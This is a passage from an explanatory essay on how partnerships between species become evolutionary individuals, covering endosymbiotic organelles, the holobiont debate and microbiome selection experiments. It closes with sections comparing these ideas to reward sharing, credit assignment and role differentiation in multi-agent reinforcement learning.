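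The missing extensions and filled gaps make import the best explanation for many of these proteins. Greater abundance alone would not prove that a protein had crossed every membrane, since some proteins might stick to the outside. How the proteins get in is unknown. The preprint *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast* reports that two layers of host material surround the nitroplast and open in places while it fixes nitrogen during the day. It proposes that the alga controls access to the organelle this way.

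The nitroplast imports proteins from its host, although none of its own genes are known to have moved to the host. A host can evidently begin by sending in proteins that it already makes, or whose genes it acquired from other bacteria. Mitochondria may therefore have begun importing proteins before most of their genes moved to the nucleus, although the nitroplast example doesn't establish that they did.

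The diazoplast is a close relative of the nitroplast and also fixes nitrogen. Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues (2025), in *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis*, examined two species of the diatom *Epithemia*. One had scrambled, non-working pieces of diazoplast DNA in its nucleus, and the other had none. Yet the diazoplast has been a permanent part of these cells for millions of years, as the diatoms split into new species. It is the youngest of the four, so import on a larger scale may still evolve. But if "organelle" requires protein import, two partners can survive and reproduce together for a very long time before the symbiont counts as an organelle.

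### Bacteria implanted in a fungus

In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) created new partnerships to observe the earliest generations. They softened the wall of young *Rhizopus microsporus* cells with enzymes, pierced it with a hollow tip less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and injected up to about 30 bacteria at pressures of up to 6.5 bar.

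*Escherichia coli* multiplied quickly and formed clumps. The fungus walled them off and kept growing elsewhere, and no bacteria turned up in its spores. Natural selection could not have improved this pairing because the fungus did not pass the bacteria on to its offspring.

The researchers then injected *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally in some strains of the fungus, into a strain that doesn't host it. The bacteria spread without provoking new walls, and some reached the spores. The bacteria glowed green, so a sorting machine could pick out the spores that contained them. Starting from one injected fungus, the researchers founded ten lines and grew each new generation only from spores with bacteria. After seven rounds they kept three of the best lines separate and pooled the rest for three more rounds.

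| | Start | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spores with bacteria that germinated | 6.3% | 75% |
| Share of all spores that contained bacteria and could germinate | 0.0006% | 14% on average, 25% in the best line |

At the start, 63 per cent of spores without bacteria germinated, and far fewer of those with bacteria did. By round ten, the difference had disappeared, although spores with bacteria still germinated later.

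To find out which partner had adapted, the researchers put the original bacteria into the evolved fungus. In the first round, 88 per cent of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 39 per cent when they paired the original bacteria with the original fungus. They found nine common mutations in the fungus, across four lines, and none in the bacteria. Their method could have missed large DNA rearrangements, but both results suggest that the host did most of the adapting. Evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria. In the original pairing, spores with fewer bacteria germinated better, so limiting the symbiont's numbers was probably part of the improvement.

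The partnership still depended on the sorting machine, which acted as a scaffold. Without sorting, the original pairing almost vanished within one round, and the evolved one was present in fewer than one spore in 100,000 after four or five rounds. In nature, a benefit to the host would have to replace the sorting. All ten lines produced rhizoxin, a toxin that protects natural hosts from amoebae and nematodes, but the researchers did not test whether it could sustain the new partnership.

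### What predicts dependence

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, looked for general patterns in 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and fungi. They collected experiments in which researchers had removed the symbiont, and measured the host's dependence by its loss of fitness.

| Symbionts removed | Average loss of host fitness |
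|---|---|
| Inherited from a parent | 52% |
| Acquired from the environment | 21% |
| Provide nutrients | 43% |
| Provide defence | 28% |
| Inherited and provide nutrients | 61% |
| Acquired from the environment and provide nutrients | 19% |

Nutrients may matter more because hosts need them in every generation, while defence helps only when enemies are present. But this comparison is less reliable because the results of experiments on defensive symbionts depend heavily on how many enemies the researchers add. Among the 54 partnerships with known ages, older ones did not show greater dependence. Hosts were also not significantly more dependent on symbionts that live inside their cells than on those that live outside them.

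The effect of transmission is probably real, but its size is uncertain. After accounting for the hosts' family tree, Fisher and colleagues estimated a difference of 39 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval that just included zero. When they used only fecundity measures, the interval excluded zero. There are also clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* can't live without bacteria that each generation acquires from the sea. Aphids inherit the defensive symbiont *Regiella* but lose little without it.

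The comparison can't establish the direction of causation. Vertical transmission gives partners time to adapt to each other, but a host that already needs its symbiont gains more by passing it on reliably. Both processes could operate in the same lineage and reinforce each other.

### Control by the nucleus

Queller's term "egalitarian" fits these transitions in that both partners continue to reproduce, but they don't have equal control over when and how. Nuclear genes supply most of a mitochondrion's proteins, including ones it needs to divide. *Paulinella* supplies its chromatophores with proteins for copying DNA and regulating genes. The single-celled parasite *Angomonas deanei* is known to send only seven proteins to its bacterial symbiont, but three of them gather where the symbiont divides. Each parasite has exactly one symbiont until just before the parasite divides.

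This control can begin early in a partnership. Cereal weevils acquired their present symbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*, about 20 million years ago, and the bacterium's genome is still large. The weevils already make a small protein, ColA, that enters the bacteria and helps regulate their growth and keep them in place.

Gene loss makes the relationship still more unequal. Inherited symbionts live in small, isolated populations, where harmful mutations can persist by chance, and they can rarely get replacements for lost genes from other bacteria. The host can compensate with its own genes or genes acquired from other organisms. Each time it does, the symbiont can lose another gene and become less able to live alone. The host may come to need the symbiont as much as the symbiont needs the host, even as the symbiont's genome deteriorates.

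Even if the partners needed each other equally, they would not have equal alternatives. *B. bigelowii* can lose its nitroplast and survive in the laboratory if researchers supply nitrogen compounds, but attempts to grow UCYN-A by itself had failed when *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* appeared. Even a very old partner can be replaced. In the ancestors of cereal weevils, *Sodalis* replaced an earlier symbiont, *Nardonella*. Other weevils still carry *Nardonella* after more than 100 million years together. It has only about 200 protein-coding genes and does little except make tyrosine, an amino acid that the weevils need to build their hard outer covering.

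## Hosts and their microbes: the dispute over holobionts

Aphids inherit *Buchnera* from their mothers, but animals and plants also carry many microbes they pick up from food, soil, water or unrelated hosts. A holobiont is a host together with all its microbes, and a hologenome is all their genes combined. Some biologists argue that natural selection acts on whole holobionts. If they are right, nearly every animal and plant belongs to a higher-level individual made of hundreds of species.

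### The claim and the objections

In 2008 Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg proposed that biologists treat the holobiont as "the unit of natural selection in evolution". Much of the support for this idea comes from how closely hosts and microbes work together. In *Holobionts as Units of Selection and a Model of Their Population Dynamics* (2017), Roughgarden, Gilbert and colleagues note that a cow cannot digest grass without the microbes in its rumen, and that the algae inside a reef coral can pass up to 95 per cent of the carbon compounds they make to their host. In mice and zebrafish, the gut does not develop normally without bacteria.

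In *Host Biology in Light of the Microbiome* (2015), Bordenstein and Theis compare a microbe in the gut to a gene in the nucleus. Both can affect the host's traits, and both can become more common in the host population. The comparison works only if particular microbes stay with particular host genes long enough for selection to act on the combination. They call this the "debatable and testable issue", and think microbes could meet the condition by passing from parent to offspring or by reliably colonising the same kind of host from the environment.

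Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, reply that a host can come to depend on microbes that never evolved to help it. Many plants time their flowering by day length, which did not evolve to help them. Vertebrate guts may similarly have evolved to use bacteria that were always present. Moran and Sloan also ask what would stop microbes from evolving to multiply at the host's expense. Douglas and Werren (2016), in *Holes in the Hologenome*, add that a few microbes may stay with a host lineage, but a whole community is unlikely to do so. They prefer to call a host and its microbes an ecological community, whose members may help or harm one another.

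### What "unit of selection" means

Theis, Dheilly and colleagues (2016), in *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right*, answered that the word "holobiont" covers any host and its microbes, including harmful and temporary ones. By this definition, holobionts exist, but some may not be units of selection. The concept's founders have also softened their claim. *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* describes the holobiont as "an independent level of selection", which allows for other levels.

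In *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, Douglas and Inkpen summarise four meanings of "unit of selection" that the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has separated. The term can mean something that gets copied, something that interacts as a whole with its environment (an interactor), something that benefits from selection, or something that has adaptations. A cow and its rumen microbes are an interactor, because the cow's survival depends on what they digest together. But a calf does not receive a copy of the whole community. Critics who deny that holobionts are units of selection usually mean that holobionts don't get copied, while defenders often mean that holobionts are interactors, so both can be right.

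Douglas and Inkpen doubt that even the second meaning picks out holobionts. A honeybee's success depends on flowers, which are outside its holobiont, and it probably doesn't depend on every microbe in its gut. This is a good objection to treating all holobionts as one kind. But it leaves open whether some hosts and microbes have gone through a transition in individuality, which requires the partnership itself to reproduce and pass on its differences.

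### Wasps that die with their bacteria

The best-known experiments in the dispute used *Nasonia*, a genus of tiny parasitic wasps. When *N. vitripennis* mates with *N. giraulti*, the hybrid daughters survive, but about 90 per cent of those daughters' sons die as larvae. Robert Brucker and Seth Bordenstein reported in *Science* in 2013 that most of these males survived if they grew up without bacteria. When they fed bacteria to germ-free hybrids, the deaths resumed. Brucker and Bordenstein concluded that each species' genes and gut bacteria had adapted to each other, and that crossing the species disrupted this adaptation.

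James Chandler and Michael Turelli objected in the same journal in 2014 that the results also fit a conventional explanation. Hybrids inherit nuclear genes that work badly together, and these could weaken the gut or the immune system so much that ordinary bacteria become lethal. Removing the bacteria would save the hybrids under either explanation. The experiments therefore show that bacteria contribute to the deaths, but not that the bacteria evolved together with the wasps.

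Later transplant experiments tested the match between hosts and microbes more directly. In 2016 Andrew Brooks, Bordenstein and others reported in *PLOS Biology* that *Nasonia* wasps survived less well with microbes from another wasp species than with those of their own. Deer mice that received microbes from distantly related rodents digested their food less efficiently. The hosts in these experiments did better with their usual microbes, but the same pattern would appear if hosts had adapted to the microbes they normally meet and those microbes had never adapted to them.

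### Matching family trees

Closely related hosts often have similar communities of microbes, a pattern that Brucker and Bordenstein named phylosymbiosis. Moran and Sloan point out that showerheads also have characteristic microbes, because only some kinds can live there. In the same way, related hosts have similar guts and may simply pick up similar bacteria from the environment.

The evidence is stronger when the bacteria's evolutionary tree matches the hosts'. In 2016 Andrew Moeller and colleagues found such a match for two families of gut bacteria in humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas. Members of a third family had moved between host species. In 2022 Taichi Suzuki, Ruth Ley and others compared the genomes of 1,225 people in Africa, Asia and Europe with those of their gut bacteria, and found parallel histories for many bacterial species. The species with the closest match tended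 to have small genomes and to tolerate oxygen poorly, which suggests a long history of living inside hosts.

But the evolutionary trees of hosts and their bacteria can match without bacteria passing from parent to child. If two human populations separate and each keeps its bacteria, the trees will match even when children catch most of their bacteria from neighbours. Moran and Sloan add that matching trees cannot show that either partner changed in response to the other. Species that never interact can split in parallel when the same mountain range or sea divides them.

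### How much offspring inherit

Biologists also disagree about what counts as vertical transmission. Roughgarden and colleagues include microbes that a newborn picks up in the birth canal or from its mother's milk. They also include the bacteria that a young koala needs to digest eucalyptus, which it gets from special faeces its mother feeds it for several days. In each case the microbes come directly from the parent, without first mixing with those of other hosts.

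In 2023 Mireia Valles-Colomer and colleagues measured how bacteria pass between people by comparing strains. When a mother and her infant had the same species of gut bacterium, they had the same strain about half the time. For people who lived together, the median was 12 per cent. Mothers are therefore an important source of gut bacteria, but far from the only one.

A microbiome can also be heritable because host genes influence which microbes settle, wherever those microbes come from. In 2021, Laura Grieneisen and colleagues estimated this heritability using 16,234 samples collected from 585 wild baboons over 14 years. Of the microbiome traits they examined, 97 per cent were significantly heritable, but on average the baboons' genes explained only about 7 per cent of the variation. Selection on baboons could therefore change their microbiomes slowly by changing baboon genes. That would be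 ordinary evolution of the host, just as when selection changes the thickness of its fur.

### Selecting microbiomes in mice

Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*, tested whether selection could change an animal's behaviour through its microbes while its genes stayed the same. They first compared two inbred lines of mice and found that the line from New York State travelled 269 per cent further in their cages than the line from Brazil. When germ-free mice of a third line received microbes from one of these two lines, those with New York microbes travelled only 15 per cent further than those with Brazilian microbes. The microbes could account for some of the difference between the lines, but probably not much.

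The researchers then put faeces from one New York female into the cages of 16 young germ-free males, which ate some of it and acquired the microbes. Two weeks later, the researchers chose the two least active of eight males as donors for the next set of mice. In a control line, they chose two of eight at random. They repeated this for four rounds in four parallel experiments, using 311 mice in all. Every new recipient came from a separately bred germ-free colony, so the mice themselves could not evolve.

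In the selected lines, the median distance was 18.9 per cent below the starting value after three rounds and 9.8 per cent below it after four. Only the fall after three rounds was statistically significant, and only when the researchers corrected for body weight and differences between batches. The control lines showed no significant fall. These tests compared each kind of line with its own starting value, which is weaker evidence than comparing the selected and control lines directly.

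*Lactobacillus* bacteria are a plausible cause. They became more common in the selected lines than in the controls, and mice with more of them tended to move less. In separate tests, mice given *Lactobacillus johnsonii* or indolelactic acid, a substance it makes, were less active. The groups were small (12 and 5 treated mice, with 8 controls each), and the tests measured activity in a different setting.

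The experiment suggests that a complex microbiome can carry a selected trait from one animal to the next, though the effect was modest. An earlier experiment of the same type with fruit flies found no significant effect after four rounds. The mouse experiment also depended on a scaffold, in which the researchers chose the donors, supplied recipients without microbes of their own and kept other sources of microbes away. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that such faithful transmission from a single animal is unrealistic in nature.

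### When selection on the whole can work

van Vliet and Doebeli (2019), in *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution*, modelled the harder case, in which microbes help their host at a cost to themselves. Helpers raise the host's reproduction but multiply more slowly than other microbes in the same host. The Price equation gives a rough version of the condition for helpers to spread. Suppose that

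- a host with only helpers leaves a fraction b more offspring than a host with none;
- helpers grow more slowly by a fraction c in each microbial generation;
- T microbial generations pass in each host generation;
- r is the relatedness of microbes in the same host, compared with the whole population.

Let x be the helpers' share of all microbes, and suppose it is small. If offspring get their microbes from their parents, selection between hosts raises x by about b × r × x(1 − x) per host generation. Competition within hosts lowers it by about c × T × (1 − r) × x(1 − x). Helpers therefore spread if

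b × r > c × T × (1 − r)

This is like Hamilton's rule, except that the helpers' loss builds up over the host's life. The table shows how large b must be if helpers grow just 0.1 per cent more slowly.

| Microbial generations per host generation | Extra host offspring needed if r = 0.5 | Extra host offspring needed if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 38% |
| 500 | 50% | 950% |

The lower right-hand figure is far too large. Microbes also have more time to move between hosts when the hosts are long-lived, which lowers r. If 1 per cent of the microbes in each host come from the general population in every microbial generation, a difference between hosts shrinks to 61 per cent of its original size after 50 generations and to less than 1 per cent after 500. Van Vliet and Doebeli accordingly find that costly helping can evolve when hosts have short generations and parents supply most of the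 microbes. A small insect with inherited bacteria is a good candidate, but a human gut is a poor one because, if gut bacteria divided once a day, about 10,000 bacterial generations would pass between a person's birth and that of their child.

None of this applies when a microbe can help its host without lowering its own fitness. Rumen microbes release fatty acids as waste when they ferment grass, and the cow absorbs them. Here c is zero, so there is no conflict, and the microbes can feed the cow without any selection on the holobiont.

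Roughgarden and colleagues asked whether selection on hosts can change how common a microbe is. Their model combines infection from the environment, microbial growth inside the host, transmission from parents and selection on hosts that carry different numbers of microbes. In *Holobiont Evolution*, Roughgarden later distinguished lineal inheritance, in which young hosts get microbes from their own parents, from collective inheritance, in which they get them from a pool to which all the parents contributed. Selection on holobionts can work in both cases. It can work under collective inheritance because hosts with useful microbes survive more often and so put more of those microbes into the pool.

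For example, suppose 100 young hosts each acquire one founding bacterium from the water, and half of the founders are helpers. Of the hosts with helpers, 60 per cent survive, and each survivor releases 500 bacteria. Of the other hosts, only 20 per cent survive, but each survivor releases 1,000. The water then receives 15,000 helpers and 10,000 non-helpers, so the helpers' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent even though no host passes bacteria directly to its offspring.

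This depends on each host starting with very few bacteria. If every host took in a large, even mixture, all hosts would survive equally well and helpers would make up only a third of the bacteria released. It also depends on most of the pool coming from hosts. If the water already held 975,000 free-living bacteria, half of them helpers, the helpers' share would rise only to 50.25 per cent. Moran and Sloan give the real example of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can do great harm in human lungs but lives mainly in soil, so what happens in lungs probably has little effect on its evolution.

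Vertical transmission is therefore not strictly necessary, as Roughgarden argues, but something has to make hosts differ and get their microbes into later hosts. The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since van Vliet and Doebeli ask specifically when selection can favour help that reduces the helper's own fitness. Both models are also much simpler than a real gut microbiome. In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) note that earlier work on multilevel selection dealt with interactions between only two types, and they have begun to simulate many.

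### Lichens, biofilms and a bacterium with passengers

Lichens, which have no animal or plant host, show how the way a partnership reproduces affects whether it forms lineages of its own. A lichen is a fungus that houses algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Many lichens shed small packets that contain both partners, so a new lichen can inherit the whole combination, and lineages of lichens can form. Others spread through fungal spores, which have to meet a suitable partner where they land, so they mostly form lineages of fungi that repeatedly acquire new algae. Some species do both. In 2016 Toby Spribille and colleagues found yeasts in the outer layer of many lichens, so a packet with one fungus and one alga may not contain every member.

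Biofilms, such as dental plaque, are layers of microbes held together by a slime they produce. Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso have argued that biofilms with several species can be evolutionary individuals, because their members cooperate, exchange genes and settle in a regular order. Ellen Clarke replied in 2016 that biofilms lack the mechanisms to respond to selection as wholes. For most biofilms, Clarke has the better case. A regular order of arrival does not require inheritance, since forests also regrow in a fairly regular order after a fire. If the cells that leave one biofilm settle among cells from many others, the new biofilm has no particular parent.

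*Chlorochromatium aggregatum*, which lives in lakes, comes much closer to being an individual. It has a colourless swimming bacterium at its centre, surrounded by green bacteria that photosynthesise but can't swim. The central cell carries the others towards light and the sulphide they need. All the cells divide at about the same time, and each half of the central cell leaves with a share of the green ones, so the daughters inherit both partners. Because the cells divide together, a green cell has little chance to outbreed its neighbours.

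Yet Jörg Overmann's team has grown the green bacterium alone in the laboratory, although it seems to live only in these groups in nature. The team had not managed to grow the central bacterium alone when it published the genomes of both partners in 2013. *Chlorochromatium* thus seems to be an evolutionary individual that meets West and colleagues' condition of mutual dependence only in nature, if at all.

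### The song and the singers

Ford Doolittle, one of the biologists who introduced the idea of selfish DNA, has proposed that both sides of the holobiont dispute are looking at the wrong things. With Austin Booth in 2017 and Andrew Inkpen in 2018, he argued that "it's the song, not the singer", meaning that selection can act on a pattern of interactions while the organisms that carry it out come and go.

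His main example is the nitrogen cycle. Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into gas. Each step leaves a product that some other microbe can use. As long as the cycle runs, it creates opportunities for new species to take over its steps, so it can outlast any of the species involved. In the same way, a song survives as long as new singers learn it, and songs that attract more singers last longer.

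Some microbial communities keep their functions while their members change. Catherine Burke and colleagues reported in 2011 that samples of bacteria from the seaweed *Ulva australis* were only 15 per cent similar in their species but 70 per cent similar in the functions of their genes. A biologist tracking these functions would see the same pattern return from one seaweed to the next, even though the species would show little inheritance.

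But a pattern can return without selection among patterns. If every seaweed offers the same sugars and the same surface, bacteria that can use them will settle on each one. Selection on each bacterial species is then enough to explain why the pattern returns, much as it is for bacteria in showerheads. To support Doolittle's stronger claim, researchers would need to find rival patterns and show that some persist or recur more often because they are better at recruiting organisms.

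The account also requires a broader idea of selection than Lewontin's. The nitrogen cycle has no offspring, and there is only one on Earth. Doolittle and Inkpen answer that selection can favour things that persist as well as things that reproduce. This reasonably explains why some patterns are common, but persistence does little to align the interests of the participants. A microbe that uses nitrate gains energy immediately, whether or not its activity helps the cycle to continue. Even if songs evolve, they are not fitness-maximising units of the kind West and colleagues describe.

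### Which partnerships qualify

David Queller and Joan Strassmann applied their scale of cooperation and conflict to partnerships between species in 2016. They concluded that a few pairs of animals and bacteria count as joint organisms but most do not. Applying the same scale more widely, with inheritance and dependence alongside it, gives the following picture:

| Partnership | Do offspring inherit the combination? | Cooperation and conflict | Can either partner live alone? |
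|---|---|---|---|
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Yes | High cooperation, little conflict | No |
| *Chlorochromatium* | Yes | High cooperation, little known conflict | The green partner can, in the laboratory |
| Lichen that sheds mixed packets | Usually | High cooperation, some possible conflict | Often, in the laboratory |
| Bobtail squid and *Vibrio fischeri* | No | High cooperation, conflict limited by the squid | Yes |
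| Mouse and its gut microbes | In part | Mixed | The mouse and many of the microbes can |
| Biofilm of many species | Rarely | Mixed | Usually |

Only the aphid and *Buchnera* clearly meet both of West and colleagues' conditions. Moran and Sloan, who reject the general claim about holobionts, agree that selection has shaped this pair as a unit. *Chlorochromatium* and some lichens are plausible evolutionary individuals, but their partners may not depend on each other completely. A mouse with all its gut microbes does not qualify, even if some of its bacterial species have stayed with mice for a long time.

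The squid and its bacteria show most clearly that partners can cooperate without being inherited together. Young squid collect *V. fischeri* from seawater, and the bacteria produce light in a special organ. Adults release large numbers of them every dawn, so bacteria from many squid mix before the next generation takes them up. Mutants that can't glow persist poorly in the organ, so selection there favors bacteria that keep producing light. Policing by the host can therefore maintain close cooperation between species, even though a young squid inherits only the ability to select its bacteria.

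## AI teams trained on a shared reward

Engineers who train a team of AI agents have far more control over its members than a bobtail squid has over its bacteria. They can give every agent the same reward, much as fair meiosis gives every gene the same chance of being passed on. They can also give every agent identical software, much as the cells of a clone have identical genes. Neither a shared reward nor identical software determines which agent should do which task.

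### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The word "agent" applies here whether or not assuming a goal helps to predict the program's behaviour. Researchers call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

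Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in the same environment. This is harder than training a single agent because each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. When a team has a shared reward, every agent in it receives the same training signal. Agents can also share parameters, so that one set of weights controls several of them.

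OpenAI used both individual and shared rewards to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so the final result is little help in judging any one of them. The researchers therefore awarded points for events during the game as well as for winning. Some points went to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. Others went to all five heroes, such as 5 for winning.

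### Team spirit and relatedness

The researchers then mixed each hero's points with the team's average:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the number of points hero i earned, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward used in training. When τ, called "team spirit", is 0, each hero learns only from its own points, and when τ is 1, all five receive the same reward.

The formula implies a version of Hamilton's rule. Suppose a hero gives up C points so that a teammate gains B. The team's average changes by (B − C)/5, so the hero's own reward changes by −(1 − τ) × C + τ × (B − C)/5. This is above zero when

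[τ/(5 − 4τ)] × B − C > 0

The fraction in brackets takes the place of relatedness.

| Team spirit τ | Equivalent relatedness | Points a teammate must gain for each point given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | More than 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | More than 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | More than 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | More than 1 |

A τ of 5/6 corresponds to the relatedness of full siblings, which is ½. Above that value, a hero that dies to save two teammates from dying gains more reward than it loses.

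OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Researchers can change τ at any time, whereas relatedness depends on which individuals share genes. A hero can't acquire a mutation that lowers its own τ, so the equivalent of a cheat can't arise and spread within the team.

Shared weights alone do not align the heroes, although clonality is enough to align the cells of a body. A gene in a clone spreads whenever it helps any of its copies to reproduce, whereas this kind of training reinforces each hero's actions according to that hero's reward. With team spirit (τ) at 0, five identical networks would learn to compete for the same gold. Parameter sharing resembles clonality in what the members inherit, but the reward has to supply the interest that clones have in one another.

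More team spirit (τ) was not always better. In small-scale tests, teams with τ at 0 learned fastest at the very start, and those with τ at 0.5 did best somewhat later. Berner and colleagues explain that a hero gets a clearer signal about its own fighting skills when its teammates' luck doesn't affect its reward. They expected a τ of 1 to be best late in training but did not test this. A second full-scale run reached the original team's level of skill with τ at only 0.8.

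### Evolving the reward

OpenAI's researchers chose τ by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues had already tried to evolve such a concern for others through group-level selection in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). In their game Cleanup, five players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player does best if the others do it.

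Each player had a policy network, which chose its actions, and could also have a small reward network. The reward network gave its player extra reward based on how many points each of the five players had recently earned. Players learned from the reward for apples plus this extra reward. Over a longer period, the researchers copied and mutated the more successful networks.

| Reward network | Who plays with whom | Apples collected in Cleanup |
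|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost none |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | Almost none |
| One per player, selected on that player's score | Random | Almost none |
| One per player, selected on that player's score | Cooperators with cooperators | Many |
| One for all five players, selected on the group's total score | Random | Many |

The Price equation explains the last row. All five players in a game had the same reward network, so reward networks did not vary within groups and their within-group term was zero. A reward network could spread only by raising the group's total. The policy networks varied within groups, and selection on them still favoured individual scores.

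Wang and colleagues say this is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because policy networks kept moving from one reward network to another. In an evolutionary transition, parts would stay with their collective. The players also had perfect information about one another's scores, which animals and most real AI systems lack. The experiment still shows that group selection can produce helpful motives where selection on individuals fails, if something prevents those motives from varying within a group.

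### Finding out who earned the reward

A shared reward removes the gain from cheating, but a member can learn little from it about whether its own actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose that a good action by one member adds 1 point to the team's total, and that each teammate's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team of n members would need about 8 × (n − 1) trials with the action, and as many without it, to measure its effect with a standard error of half a point. That is 32 of each for a team of five and 792 of each for a team of a hundred.

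A related problem is the idle agent, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues described in pairs where one agent learned a useful policy early and the other then learned to do nothing. The second agent's clumsy first attempts got in its partner's way and lowered the shared reward, so training discouraged them. An idle agent resembles a cheat in that it receives the full reward without doing any work, but it gains no advantage over its partner, whereas a cheat in a bacterial mat leaves more descendants by being idle. Punishing the idle agent would not help much, because it lacks a signal that shows it how to contribute.

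Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed, supply such a signal. Each agent receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned if agent i had done nothing. If five agents gather 3, 2, 4, 0 and 1 apples, a shared reward gives all of them credit for 10, but the difference reward of the fourth agent is 0. The agents' interests remain aligned, because agent i cannot change G₋ᵢ. Anything it does to raise Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. Hamilton's rule likewise counts only the offspring that an act adds or removes, and ignores everything else that happens in the group.

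Difference rewards have two weaknesses. Calculating them requires working out what would have happened without each agent, which may take a simulator or a learned estimate. They can also misassign credit when agents' contributions depend on one another. If two agents both press a button and one press would have been enough, each gets a difference reward of zero, although the team needed one of them to press it. If a box takes two agents to lift, an agent that tries alone gets no credit.

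### Splitting up the team's value

Value factorisation takes a different approach, in which the agents learn each member's contribution from the team's total. Sunehag's group introduced a simple version in 2018, called value decomposition networks, or VDN. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has a network that assigns a value to every action it could take, given what it observes.
2. The agents act, and the training program adds up the values of the chosen actions to predict the team's reward, including reward still to come.
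3. The program compares this prediction with what the team receives and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.
4. After training, each agent simply chooses the action to which its own network gives the highest value.

For example, a team might earn 3 when only Ann's robot works, 2 when only Ben's does, 5 when both do and 0 when neither does. If idling is worth 0, working must be worth 3 for Ann's robot and 2 for Ben's. VDN can learn these values from the team totals alone. Because the sum is highest when every term is highest, each agent can choose its own highest-valued action without comparing combinations. Five agents with ten actions each would then compare 50 values in total instead of 100,000 combinations.

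A sum of the agents' values cannot represent the reward for lifting a box that takes two agents. QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in the same year, replaces the sum with another neural network that combines the agents' values. This network can use information about the whole game during training. Its combining weights are never negative, so a higher value for one agent's action never lowers the team's predicted value, and each agent can still choose its action separately. QMIX can represent the box task exactly, by predicting a reward only when both agents' values are high.

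But neither method can represent a task in which two agents must do different things and either agent can take either role. For example, if Ann's and Ben's robots must go in opposite directions, whether Ann's should go left or right depends on which way Ben's goes. If the pair tries all four combinations of left and right equally often, the best-fitting sum in VDN gives each combination a value of one half, so neither robot learns a preference. QMIX may settle on one of the two solutions, but its estimates must be wrong for some combinations.

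### Identical members in different roles

This kind of task is even harder for agents that share their weights. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) show how much harder in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a game for an even number of agents, n. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise gets nothing.

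Agents with separate weights can earn 1 every time. If all of them follow one policy and receive the same input, each must choose 1 with the same probability p. Their expected reward is

2 × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2)

which is highest when p is ½. The best shared policy therefore earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, or 1/8 for four agents.

The loss is so large partly because the game accepts only two exact arrangements. If any even split would do, identical agents tossing coins would succeed much more often:

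| Number of agents | Success in Kuba and colleagues' game | Success if any even split counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/512 | About 1/4 |

A role label lets copies of the same network take different roles. If each copy receives its own number as an input, one set of weights can learn the rule "choose 0 if your number is in the first half, and 1 otherwise". OpenAI Five's five networks had the same weights and almost the same view of the game, but each received an extra input indicating which hero it controlled.

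Cells take on different roles in a similar way. In *Volvox carteri*, for example, a cell becomes a swimmer or a germ cell depending on its size. In both cases, the shared instructions specify what to do in each role, and something outside the instructions determines which member gets which role. OpenAI's programmers supplied the labels, whereas the *Volvox* embryo produces the differences in cell size itself.

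Kuba and colleagues prefer a different remedy, giving each agent its own weights. But improvements that agents make separately can cancel out, even when the agents share a reward. In one of their examples, two agents each choose a number, and the team's reward is the product. The agents start with averages of −0.25 and 0.25. The first agent should go up because its partner's average is positive, and the second should go down because its partner's is negative. If both move by 1, the largest step the example allows, they reach 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If they take turns, the second agent responds to its partner's new average of 0.75 by going up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues built their training methods around such turns and proved that, in theory, the team's expected reward then never falls.

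### Teams of language models

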